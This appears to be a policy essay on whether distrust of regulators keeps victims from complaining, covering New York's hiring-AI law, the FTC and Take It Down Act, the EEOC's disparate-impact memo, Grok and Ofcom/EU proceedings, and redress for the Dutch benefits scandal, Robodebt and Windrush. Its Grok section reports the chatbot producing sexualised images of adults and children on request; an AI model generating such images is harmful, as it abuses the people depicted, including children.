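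Applicants' ignorance is the better guess at why New York receives so few complaints, given what they must notice under the law, but it is still a guess. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the Comptroller advised the department to test why people so rarely complain, and the department declined to research it. The department did agree to fix its routing, instructions and record-keeping, and adopted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

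The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Biden and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

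Complaints may well rise as a result, but a rise would not show that the department's new values caused it, because its competence and publicity have also changed, all within about a year of its promise to repair the complaints system. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to repeat the test calls and ask applicants what they knew and whom they trusted, ideally before the changes took effect.

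New notice requirements could provide a cleaner test of whether ignorance keeps people from complaining. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in covered employment decisions, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants the tool's name and purpose, the data it analyses and whom to contact. Legislators dropped a requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection, so someone like Ruth would learn there that software had scored her, but not that it had marked her down for spending three years at home with small children. If complaints then rose in Connecticut while opinions of the state's government stayed the same, ignorance would be the likelier explanation for why fewer people complained before.

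### Counting harms, complaints and opinions

A good measure of reporting needs a count of harms that does not depend on complaints, like the count of gunshots that the microphones provided. The audits required by Local Law 144 could supply a rough count. Suppose 5,000 women apply to an employer whose tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men. If the women were as well qualified as the men, about 500 more would have passed at the men's rate. If five of those 500 complained, the reporting rate would be 1%. The audit cannot identify the 500, and some of the gap might reflect real differences in experience, but even a rough count would make it possible to estimate the reporting rate.

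The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those for hiring and promotion, affect employees. The study will help count harms like Ruth's only if it also covers applicants who were never hired.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to count than their victims, because one person may appear in hundreds of images and others may never find out that they appear in any. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre on the internet, cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok made 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days in late 2025. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* recommends adding questions on such abuse to national crime surveys, including the American one that researchers used to study reporting after George Floyd's murder. Asking the same questions each year would at least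 avoid comparing surveys that find victims in different ways. It would still miss people who don't know about the images, and the researchers suspect that women are less likely than men to find out.

The count of complaints has to include misdirected ones. In New York, that would mean counting the calls that 311 sent to the state labour department and the complaints that went to employers, as well as the two that reached the city.

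The third thing to measure is what people think of the regulator. People who have already complained will judge it partly on how it treated them, so researchers should survey people before anyone complains and include those who never do. New York requires employers to tell candidates about the software in advance. A researcher could survey candidates at that point, when they have all just learned that the tool exists, and ask separately whether they think the department is on their side, whether it is competent, whether complaining would put them at risk, and whether they know where to complain. Complaint records would later show which of them came forward. A second interview with anyone who received an offer from the employer could test whether the candidates who had trusted the department were more willing to accept it.

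## Cases of disputed enforcement

No published study appears to have tracked people harmed by AI to see how their opinion of a regulator affects their decision to complain. The next best evidence comes from regulators whose values people already disputed. In the three cases here, critics accuse the regulator of selective enforcement, or applying the law according to whom it helps or hurts. Critics on the left accuse two American agencies under Donald Trump, and critics on the right accuse regulators in London and Brussels.

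### Removing intimate images in the United States

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to give people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. The FTC enforces the removal rules and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, which go to the government rather than the victim.

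Before Congress had finished passing the bill in 2025, The 19th, an American news site, reported that House Democrats and victims' advocates doubted the FTC could or would enforce it. Trump had removed two Democratic commissioners, and at least a dozen staff had lost their jobs in cuts led by Elon Musk. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, thought layoffs and partisanship would make it harder to hold companies to the removal rules. House Republicans dismissed the concerns. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, has accused the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, of politicising the agency.

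Losing staff reduces an agency's competence, and partisanship casts doubt on its motives. Either would make victims think a complaint is less likely to lead to anything, but partisanship may do so for only some complaints. Musk, who was then advising Trump, owns X. Research published in late 2024 found that X removed nonconsensual intimate images only when the request invoked copyright law. A victim who believes that the government protects its friends might expect the FTC to pursue Reddit but not X.

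Civil liberties groups worried instead that the government would use the law too much. The removal rules have no exception for material of public interest, and Trump promised to use them when images of him spread. The social network Bluesky had already taken down faked images of Trump and Musk, and then restored them as newsworthy.

The FTC has responded that it is enforcing the law for everyone. On the day its powers under the Act began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. Ferguson said the Act "empowers families". The week before, he had written to 15 companies, including X, to remind them of the deadline.

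The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse, also thinks enforcement is working. Besides the letters to platforms, its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) lists FTC warnings to 12 companies whose "nudifying" tools digitally undress people in photographs, the seizure of two deepfake websites, and the first conviction, of a man who pleaded guilty in April. But the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security seized the websites, and the conviction was under the criminal part of the Act, which the FTC doesn't enforce. The only items on the list that came from the FTC are letters and a website.

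NCOSE had reasons to trust the government besides its record. The White House invited NCOSE staff to the signing of the Act, and NCOSE briefed the FTC a few weeks before the letters went out. The procedural justice account would attribute this trust to NCOSE having been heard, and the value similarity account would attribute it to a shared dislike of the pornography industry. Some of the FTC's critics see the same dislike and trust the agency less because of it. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) attacked an FTC settlement with a large platform over child sexual abuse material, and argued that the settlement would help accused offenders go free. The two sides may therefore agree on what the FTC's values are but disagree on whether it should hold them.

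The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December 2026, but it has used its older powers on behalf of people similar to those the Act protects. In October the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics, accusing the firm of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A court temporarily halted the firm's activities. The case is evidence of some concern for victims of image abuse, but it doesn't show how the FTC would treat a large platform, let alone one whose owner has ties to the president.

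### What complaints about platforms could show

The number of complaints to the FTC would be a weak measure of trust by itself. Like the number of emergency calls, it depends on how many problems there are to report as well as on how many victims report them. A victim has nothing to report to the FTC unless the platform misses the deadline for removing the image.

Unlike most harms in this field, missed requests leave a record. Platforms record when each request arrived and whether they acted on it, so a researcher with that data could calculate a reporting rate, the share of missed requests that led to a complaint. The researcher could also test whether victims believe in selective enforcement. General distrust of the FTC should lower the rate for every platform, whereas a belief that the government favours particular owners should lower it for those owners' platforms. For example, if X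 and another platform each missed 400 requests, and 20 of X's victims complained compared with 60 of the other's, general distrust could not explain the gap. The two platforms might still have different kinds of users, so the comparison would be more convincing if the gap changed when an owner fell out with the president.

For now, the clearest responses come from organisations. The advocates in The 19th's report worked on state laws alongside the federal bill. Susanna Gibson, who founded the charity My Own Image, feared that federal prosecutors would not have time for these cases and thought state cases could move faster, so she concentrated on the states. Martone and NCOSE disagree about the FTC, but both want victims to have another way to seek justice. Advocates have pushed for the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. A victim could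 use it whatever she thought of the FTC, as long as she could identify the person and pay a lawyer.

The FTC is also trying to reach people through librarians. In its announcement of *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December event for librarians, it describes them as "a trusted source for information" in their communities. A victim who distrusts Washington may still listen to her librarian, much as people in Brooklyn Park reported more problems after police worked through local leaders. A librarian can tell a victim where to complain, but can't do much for one who already knows about the website and expects the FTC to ignore her.

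### Discrimination charges that the government closed

An American in Ruth's position would normally start with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Software that marks down gaps in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it will reject more women if more women have gaps. She could rarely prove that anyone intended this, so her best argument would be disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that New York City's audits look for. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991.

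In September 2025 the commission stopped investigating such cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), an internal memo told staff that by 30 September they must close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions, and that by 31 October they must send the workers "right to sue" letters. Workers then had 90 days to sue in federal court, or until about 29 January 2026 if they received a letter on the last day. Charges that also alleged intentional discrimination could continue, according to the law firm Benesch (2025).

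Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025) traces the commission's memo to "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", an executive order that Trump signed on 23 April. According to the order, employers who fear liability for unequal results will start to balance their workforces by race and stop treating applicants as individuals, which would make the old policy the biased one.

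Opponents say the commission has no right to make that choice. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, argues that Congress wrote disparate impact into the law and that the commission has a duty to investigate such charges and try to settle them. The memo stopped both the investigations and the settlement efforts. Workers can still sue, but that right helps some workers much less than others.

In a hypothetical case, an investigation would cost a rejected applicant $200 of effort and give her a 10% chance of a $5,000 settlement. Her expected settlement is $500, so she files a charge. Once the commission closes such charges, filing only gets her permission to sue. If a lawsuit would cost her $8,000 and give her a 10% chance of winning $50,000, she would lose $3,000 on average, so she has no reason to file. An applicant who had somehow obtained the company's own test results might estimate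 her chance of winning at 50%. She would expect to gain $17,000 by suing, so she would still file.

Hiring software makes applicants who need a regulator to obtain evidence far more common than applicants who can obtain it themselves, because the employer has the evidence. A federal investigator could demand thousands of the software's scores, but a rejected applicant can do so only after finding a lawyer and starting a case.

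A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the policy itself. She had complained to the commission that strict delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more than men. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the commission dismissed her charge under the memo, and she sued the commission on 20 October 2025, arguing that the law requires it to investigate. In *Cross v. EEOC*, Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed her lawsuit on 25 November. His ruling was about who can sue and did not decide whether the policy is lawful. In *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* (2025), Maatman, Brown and Underwood, who advise employers, called the ruling at least a short-term win for employers and took it to show that a worker cannot easily use the courts to challenge how the commission runs its investigations.

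The driver's case is also relevant to remedies. The commission offered her a letter instead of the investigation she had expected, and she sued the commission. But she had filed her charge before the memo, so her case can't show whether the new policy discourages people from filing.

### More charges under a distrusted commission

The commission received 91,503 new charges in fiscal year 2025, 3.4% more than the year before. This increase at first seems to count against the idea that perceived values affect reporting, because many workers must have thought that the commission had turned against them.

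The dates considerably weaken that interpretation. Bloomberg Law published the memo on 19 September 2025 and the fiscal year ended on 30 September, so workers could have reacted to it for only about 11 days of the year. The commission receives an average of about 250 charges a day. If filings had halved as soon as the news broke, the year's total would have dropped by about 1,400, less than half of the rise.

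The year is a better test of the change of president, since Trump was in office for more than two thirds of it, but the law complicates the test. A worker normally has to file a charge before she can sue under Title VII, so someone who despises the commission but wants to go to court will still file. In the reporting rule, her benefit doesn't depend on whether the commission does anything useful. A rise in charges may therefore mean that more people wanted to keep the option of a lawsuit, perhaps because more of them had lost their jobs.

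The total number of charges can also hide some workers ceasing to file while others start. If 1% of charges (a hypothetical share) had rested only on disparate impact and all of them had disappeared, the commission would have lost fewer than 900 charges, a loss that a rise of 3,000 would easily hide. Meanwhile, workers who used to think the commission favoured other groups might have started to file, as the value similarity account predicts.

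The evidence suggests that a legal requirement can keep people coming to an office they distrust, but it doesn't show that distrust didn't reduce reporting. If the UK required people like Ruth to complain to the ICO before going to court, the ICO would learn about more cases from people who expected nothing from it. The requirement would also burden people who already find complaining too much trouble.

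Charge counts from after the memo would be more informative if they separated legal theories and showed which office the worker approached first. A worker who no longer trusts the federal commission might file with her state instead, and because many state agencies share charges with the commission, the combined count would not show the change. Even a clear drop in disparate impact charges would be hard to interpret, because the memo changed both the commission's apparent values and the actual odds of enforcement on the same day.

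### Grok and the charge of censorship

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. It produced these images, some of them of children, on a far larger scale than other AI products had in public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to take such content down quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. On 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this and said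 the investigation would continue.

The European Commission began its own proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X should have reported those risks to the Commission first (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X clearly should have done more. X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

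Musk called the British government "fascist" and, according to Fortune (2026), said that ministers "want any excuse for censorship". The American government took his side. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's undersecretary for public diplomacy, warned Britain that "nothing is off the table" if it banned X, WPTV reported. Washington had already objected when the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025. Vice President JD Vance accused the Commission of punishing X "for not engaging in censorship", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, PBS reported.

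That fine was for breaking transparency rules and had nothing to do with Grok. X has asked the EU's General Court to overturn it. ADF International, a legal group that supports X, describes the DSA as "an online censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The US government has since announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

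The EU responds that the DSA has "nothing to do with censorship" and protects users' speech by making platforms accountable. The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026) attributes the dispute to different views of what threatens speech. In American law, constitutional rights to free speech restrict only the government, so a platform that deletes a post is making its own choice, while an official who tells it what to delete threatens speech. In the EU's view, powerful companies can also threaten their users' rights, so regulating them may protect speech.

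The censorship charge is more serious for some kinds of content than for others. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) is mostly about political speech. The committee complains, for example, that European officials used voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation to influence platforms before any binding law existed. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as disinformation, but hardly anybody defends sexual images of children. Lawfare mocked Musk for responding to the outcry with pictures of himself in a bikini, since he had consented to his pictures and the women had not consented to theirs.

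People might worry that a regulator with the power to block X over Grok could later use that power for political reasons. Ofcom's work on X does cover both deepfakes and more politically sensitive content. In May, four months after opening the Grok case, it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist material. Someone who thinks Ofcom goes too far on hate speech may therefore trust it less on deepfakes, even if she has no objection to how it handles them.

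### Where the proceedings stand

Neither regulator has reached a decision on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports no provisional finding after nine months. Ofcom found that some accounts with unverified ages could reach pornography. X fixed this, and Ofcom stopped investigating the duties that protect children from legal but harmful content. It is still investigating the duties on illegal content, and promised another update later in the year. On the same day, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. Vergnolle treated the EU case as undecided on 3 December, and described intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less.

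In Britain, the louder complaint has been that Ofcom does too little. Its new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that he had heard it called slow and legalistic. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), he attributes this criticism partly to poor communication and partly to the work itself, much of which is writing the codes Ofcom needs before it can punish anyone. He also said that two Ofcom lawyers had faced 50 from Meta, TikTok and X in court that week.

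Some apparent reluctance to enforce comes from legal limits. On 3 February Ofcom determined that it had no jurisdiction in this investigation over xAI, the company that makes Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It can pursue X for what appears on X. Ofcom must also let a company respond in full to a provisional decision before it makes a final one. This gives X procedural justice, but a victim may see it as nine months of deference to the company that hurt her. In the six-country experiment on regulators, letting the offender explain itself had no reliable effect on trust, but the participants were reading stories and weren't waiting for an image to be taken down.

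YouGov found that 96% of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate at least some kinds of "undressed" images. *X 'acting to comply with UK law' after outcry over sexualised images* describes a poll in which 58% said X should be banned in the UK if it failed to crack down on images made without consent. So most people either did not see a possible ban as an excuse for censorship or did not mind if it was one. They may also have just disliked X, which 65% viewed negatively in a YouGov poll reported by Futurism. None of these questions measured trust in Ofcom, and American attitudes to European regulators divide much more sharply by party.

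### Enforcement that did not wait for victims

Both Grok cases started from public reports of what the chatbot was doing. Ofcom then tested X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. Neither regulator needed a particular victim to come forward, so distrust among victims could hardly have prevented either case.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or had their names attached to it. That is about one in six of the women and one in 110 of the men. The count includes leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time of the search.

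Shultz and colleagues fault EU rules for relying on victims to find and report the images, and for placing the strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. They want regulators to act on their own initiative. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, unlike the new American and British rules.

These women are about as well placed to complain as anyone in Europe. They have staff, know the law and can call the officials who enforce it, so if the system fails them, distrust is probably not the main reason. They also come from all the major political groups, which presumably include critics of the DSA. A researcher could ask them whether they knew about the images, whether they reported them and what they thought of the Commission. The answers would show whether politicians who call the DSA censorship still use it to have images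 of themselves removed.

### Too lenient or too zealous

Critics on the left and right both accuse regulators of bias, but the two accusations should have different effects on a victim's willingness to complain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a victim values the removal of a deepfake from X at £5,000, and puts the effort of complaining and the expected loss from exposure at £100 each. If she thinks the regulator is protecting X's owner, she might put the chance of useful action at 2%. Her expected benefit is then £100 against £200 of costs, so she does not complain. If she thinks the regulator wants any excuse to punish X, she might put the chance at 40%. Her expected benefit is then £2,000, so she may complain even if she dislikes the regulator's motives.

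She would then stay silent only if she were willing to give up more than £1,800 to avoid dealing with such a regulator. Some Republicans showed this kind of aversion when they avoided the government's insurance website, but the sicker ones mostly signed up anyway. The charge of censorship should therefore deter few victims of serious image abuse from reporting it, though it might deter people with less at stake, such as a user who sees a deepfake of a stranger.

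Accusations of leniency threaten complaint-led enforcement more than accusations of censorship do, and a regulator can attract them by giving way to critics of censorship. If Ofcom or the Commission dropped a case to end a quarrel with Washington, those critics might think better of the regulator, but few of them were likely to bring it complaints about X. Victims would learn that a platform with powerful friends can escape enforcement. The Commission has so far kept its Grok case open. In July it also approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Hopeful victims could see the approval as a concession by X, while suspicious ones could see it as a concession by the Commission.

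The dispute can also affect victims who don't follow it. Hussein of the Associated Press reported that the State Department had barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American companies suppress speech. Two of the five run HateAid, a German organisation that advises victims of online abuse, and another heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the source of the count of 23,000 images. HateAid can still advise people in Germany, but a charity that needs American donors, or whose staff have family in the United States, now has a reason to hesitate before helping someone complain about an American platform.

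## Cases of redress offered by a distrusted government

Victims who are offered redress have to decide whether to trust the people offering it. This is hardest when the government caused the harm. The Netherlands, Australia and the UK have each had to compensate people their own agencies wronged. Nobody randomised who made the offers, so the evidence comes from how people responded when the office making the offer, the amount of money or the proof required was different.

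### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay their childcare benefit. A risk-scoring model helped choose whose claims officials would check, and it counted non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials, not the model, set the debts, under rules that let them reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Parents lost jobs and homes, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

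Parents apply for redress to a recovery agency that belongs to the finance ministry, as the tax authority does. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Evaluatie van de pilot (Gelijk)waardig Herstel* (2024), an evaluation by ministry officials from outside the recovery programme, describes up to three steps:

1. **A quick check.** If the agency thinks the parent is a victim, it pays €30,000 and the government cancels what she owes to public bodies.
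2. **A full assessment.** The agency goes through each year of benefit, hears the parent's account and pays more if its formula comes to more than €30,000.
3. **Extra damages.** A parent whose real losses were higher can claim the difference. She has to make it plausible that she lost the money and that the benefits affair was the cause.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied, and the agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded those victims an average of about €40,400, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

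Many parents applied despite their distrust once the offer was large and simple. About 9,200 had applied before the government announced the €30,000 payment, and 31,325 had applied about three months later. The cabinet fell during that time, so money, publicity and an easy application explain the increase better than a sudden rise in trust.

The easy application process may also have let in people who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, called that account incorrect and incomplete, and refused to reassess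 anyone, partly because it would cause great unrest among parents. The government had already falsely accused parents of fraud, which made it harder to check them again.

### Three routes to extra damages

Parents and the state clashed most over the third step. Officials avoided the word "evidence" in their evaluation because it reminded parents of the tax authority and suggested that nobody believed them yet. A burden of proof normally deters people because it takes effort to meet. These parents also read it as a sign of what the ministry thought of them, so their distrust is hard to separate from the burden of proof.

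Parents could originally claim extra damages only through the Committee for Actual Damages, a body of outside experts that advised the recovery agency. In 2023 the ministry began testing two other routes. In one, its own staff negotiated settlements with parents they had invited or others had referred. In the other, parents went to Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (roughly "equal and dignified recovery"), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, a member of the Dutch royal family. The foundation pairs each parent with a volunteer who writes down the parent's full account of what happened. If the parent wishes, an analyst then calculates the damages from a list of standard amounts.

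The evaluation compared the three in spring 2024:

| | Committee | Ministry's own settlements | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents signed up | 2,791 | 100 | 1,862 |
| Decisions or settlements | 500 | 16 | 91 |
| Average time | 60 weeks | 13 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Running cost per parent | €36,000 | €7,000 | €2,760–4,350 |
| Average extra payment | €18,000 | €85,200 | €128,000 |

Ninety-five percent of the first parents to use the foundation's route signed a settlement, while parents who went through the committee objected to about 55% of its decisions. The foundation's independence may have contributed to this gap, but its payments were also about seven times as large, arrived in about a third of the time and required less proof.

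The two percentages also measure different choices. A parent who objects to a decision can normally keep the money in the meantime, so she risks little, while a parent who refuses to sign a settlement gets nothing from it. A parent who signs gives up any further claim. Even if both groups had the same trust and received equal offers, the foundation's percentage would probably have been higher.

In the ministry's own trial, its staff were the quickest of the three and offered far more than the committee did, which is a reason not to assume that the state is inherently slow and ungenerous. But the trial's sixteen hand-picked cases are little evidence of how the ministry would have dealt with thousands.

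The foundation's route was cheap to run, but the running cost and average payment together came to about €132,000 per parent, compared with €54,000 for the committee. The ministry had budgeted for settlements of €10,000 to €15,000. In July 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported in a headline that the foundation's route was turning out more expensive. Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel reprinted the headline in its newsletter.

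Evidence on satisfaction is thin. The officials interviewed only eight parents, all put forward by the foundation, who liked both the process and the result. Some said the process had helped restore their trust in the government, while others said it was unrelated to their trust. One had dropped out over money rather than values, because the list of damages left out business and future losses. Parents also gave good ratings to the case managers at the state's recovery agency, who listen to their account and apologise on the government's behalf. This suggests that kind treatment can matter to parents even when it comes from the state.

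Several of the eight said they would never have gone to the committee if the foundation hadn't existed. They resemble the Republicans who would buy health insurance through a private website but not the government's. Their accounts are the most direct evidence in the evaluation that a change of office can bring people forward, but this evidence comes from a handful of people whom the foundation chose.

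### Choosing the slower office

A better comparison became possible in December 2025, when the ministry opened its own online route, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"). The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) announced that both routes would use a single list of damages based on the foundation's, so the two offices should make similar offers and ask for similar proof.

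Four in five parents choose the foundation, although the ministry's route is also much faster. Parents who use the ministry's route can expect an offer after about a month, while the foundation takes three times as long and has a queue in some regions, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

This is the strongest evidence in any of the three countries that victims prefer an office other than the one that harmed them. Speed can't explain the choice, and the amounts and the standard of proof shouldn't either. Distrust of the ministry could explain it, and so could value similarity, since parents helped design the foundation's approach. But parents may just want someone to listen to them, which the online form doesn't offer. They may also not know or believe that the amounts are now the same. In 2024 about 40% of the foundation's parents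 had heard of it from their lawyers, and a lawyer who had seen the foundation's early settlements would have had good reason to send the next client there.

Parents who choose a route do not necessarily accept the offer, and the newer figures don't give a reliable acceptance rate. By early July 2026 the ministry's route had dealt with just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed. Some of the other 425 or so were probably still deciding.

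The foundation's popularity has slowed it down. It completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, by the MP Moinat (2026), cited a report in the newspaper Trouw that parents were waiting 180 days for the foundation to take up their claim. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the foundation is short of volunteer writers, and that Palmen asked people watching a parliamentary debate to sign up. She expects a year's delay to cost about €200 million.

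The state's old route was even worse. Palmen estimated that the committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government is moving parents out of it. Parents who had chosen neither route by 1 September 2026 went to the ministry's by default, though they can still switch. *Notitie verbetervoorstellen voor de hersteloperatie toeslagen vanuit het perspectief van ouders* (2025), a note proposing improvements to the operation, warned against this kind of hurry, arguing that speeding things up without regard to how parents experience it, or by limiting their legal protection, eventually backfires.

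The foundation is also less independent than parents might assume. It works under a contract with the finance ministry, which must agree to changes in the list of damages, checks each settlement and signs it for the state. In a November 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one MP said that parents had trusted the foundation because they felt somebody was listening. The MP also regretted the foundation's ugly public row with the ministry. The following spring the Oudercommissie, a committee that represents affected parents, wrote to the ministry twice about its deadlock with the foundation. Parents who had gone to the foundation instead of the ministry could still have to wait for the ministry to act.

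### Robodebt

Australia had about nine times as many victims as the Netherlands has recognised, and it refunded most of them without requiring them to trust anyone. Between 2015 and 2019 its benefits agency, Centrelink, raised debts by comparing the income people had reported with their annual tax records. The calculation, which became known as Robodebt, was simple arithmetic and used no machine learning. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. His tax record shows A$26,000. Robodebt spread this over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so he appeared to have been earning while he claimed benefits.

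Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients had to disprove debts the government said they owed, often with payslips from years before. Many couldn't, or gave up and paid. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the independent tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Centrelink didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped only the person who had challenged the debt.

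After the government conceded in court that such debts were unlawful, it announced in May 2020 that it would refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. Most did not need to apply. Victims also brought a class action, in which one case covers everybody affected unless they opt out. In June 2021 a judge approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. Shared equally among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each before legal costs.

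Hundreds of people objected to the settlement, a tiny fraction of those it covered, but that isn't evidence that the rest thought it fair. In an opt-out case, everyone who doesn't opt out counts as accepting, whether they distrust the government, are content with A$280 or never opened the letter. This helps victims who would never have come forward, but it means the number who accepted can't be used to measure whether trust affects acceptance.

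Later evidence about officials' motives reopened the case. After a change of government, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and described how officials had continued with it despite legal advice that it needed a change in the law. The class action's lawyers used this evidence, which the victims did not have when they settled in 2021, to challenge the first settlement. The new claim accused officials of knowingly abusing their powers, so it depended on what they had known and intended. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original sum, subject to the court's approval.

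Compensation is also easier to offer and accept after a change of government. The Labor government that agreed to the second settlement had opposed Robodebt, which its predecessor had run. The larger offer cannot be attributed specifically to the inquiry's independence or to the new government's sympathy.

Evidence on whether Robodebt victims went back to Centrelink is mostly anecdotal. People told the Royal Commission about lasting fear of the agency and of official letters. Counting benefit claims wouldn't show how many stayed away, because the pandemic roughly doubled the number of people on unemployment payments in 2020, just after Robodebt ended. Many who needed the money had nowhere else to go, so a person could fear Centrelink and still claim from it, just as a deepfake victim can report to a government she dislikes.

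### The Windrush compensation scheme

In the British case, which involved no AI, people did have to come forward to the department that had harmed them. In 2018 it became widely known that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had treated many legal residents as illegal immigrants because they lacked papers. Most had come from the Caribbean before 1973, often as children. They are known as the Windrush generation, after a ship that brought an early group in 1948. Some lost jobs, homes or health care, and the Home Office detained or deported others.

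The Home Office opened the Windrush compensation scheme in 2019 and ran it itself, estimating at first that 15,000 people would be eligible. In November 2021 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported that about 20% of that number had applied by the end of September and 5.8% had received any payment, or roughly 3,000 applicants and 870 people paid. At least 23 applicants had died before receiving anything. The Home Office later cut its rough estimate to 11,500, but even on that figure only about a quarter had applied.

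The committee wanted the government to hand the scheme to an independent organisation, partly because some victims were afraid to approach the Home Office. The government refused, mainly because it said a transfer would delay payments. The queues at the Dutch foundation suggest that this was a reasonable worry. But the government's argument addressed only the complaint about slowness, not the one about trust, and the scheme was already slow.

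Distrust was only one of the possible reasons for the low number of applications:

- **Low offers.** The lowest award for the effect on a person's life was £250 until December 2020, when the Home Office raised it to £10,000. Nine months later four in five of the people it had first expected still hadn't applied. In the Netherlands, applications more than tripled within about three months of a large flat payment.
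- **Burden of proof.** Applicants had to document losses going back decades. For some losses, the scheme at first set a standard close to the one in criminal trials, and the Home Office later relaxed it. People who had got into trouble for lacking papers were especially unlikely to have them.
- **Slowness.** Anybody who asked an earlier applicant how it had gone would probably have heard that they were still waiting.
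- **Poor information.** Many victims were elderly, some lived abroad, and the scheme did not pay for a lawyer to help with the claim.
- **Fear.** The Home Office promised not to pass applicants' details to its immigration enforcement staff. Since the same department employed both, the promise was worth only as much as people's trust in the department.

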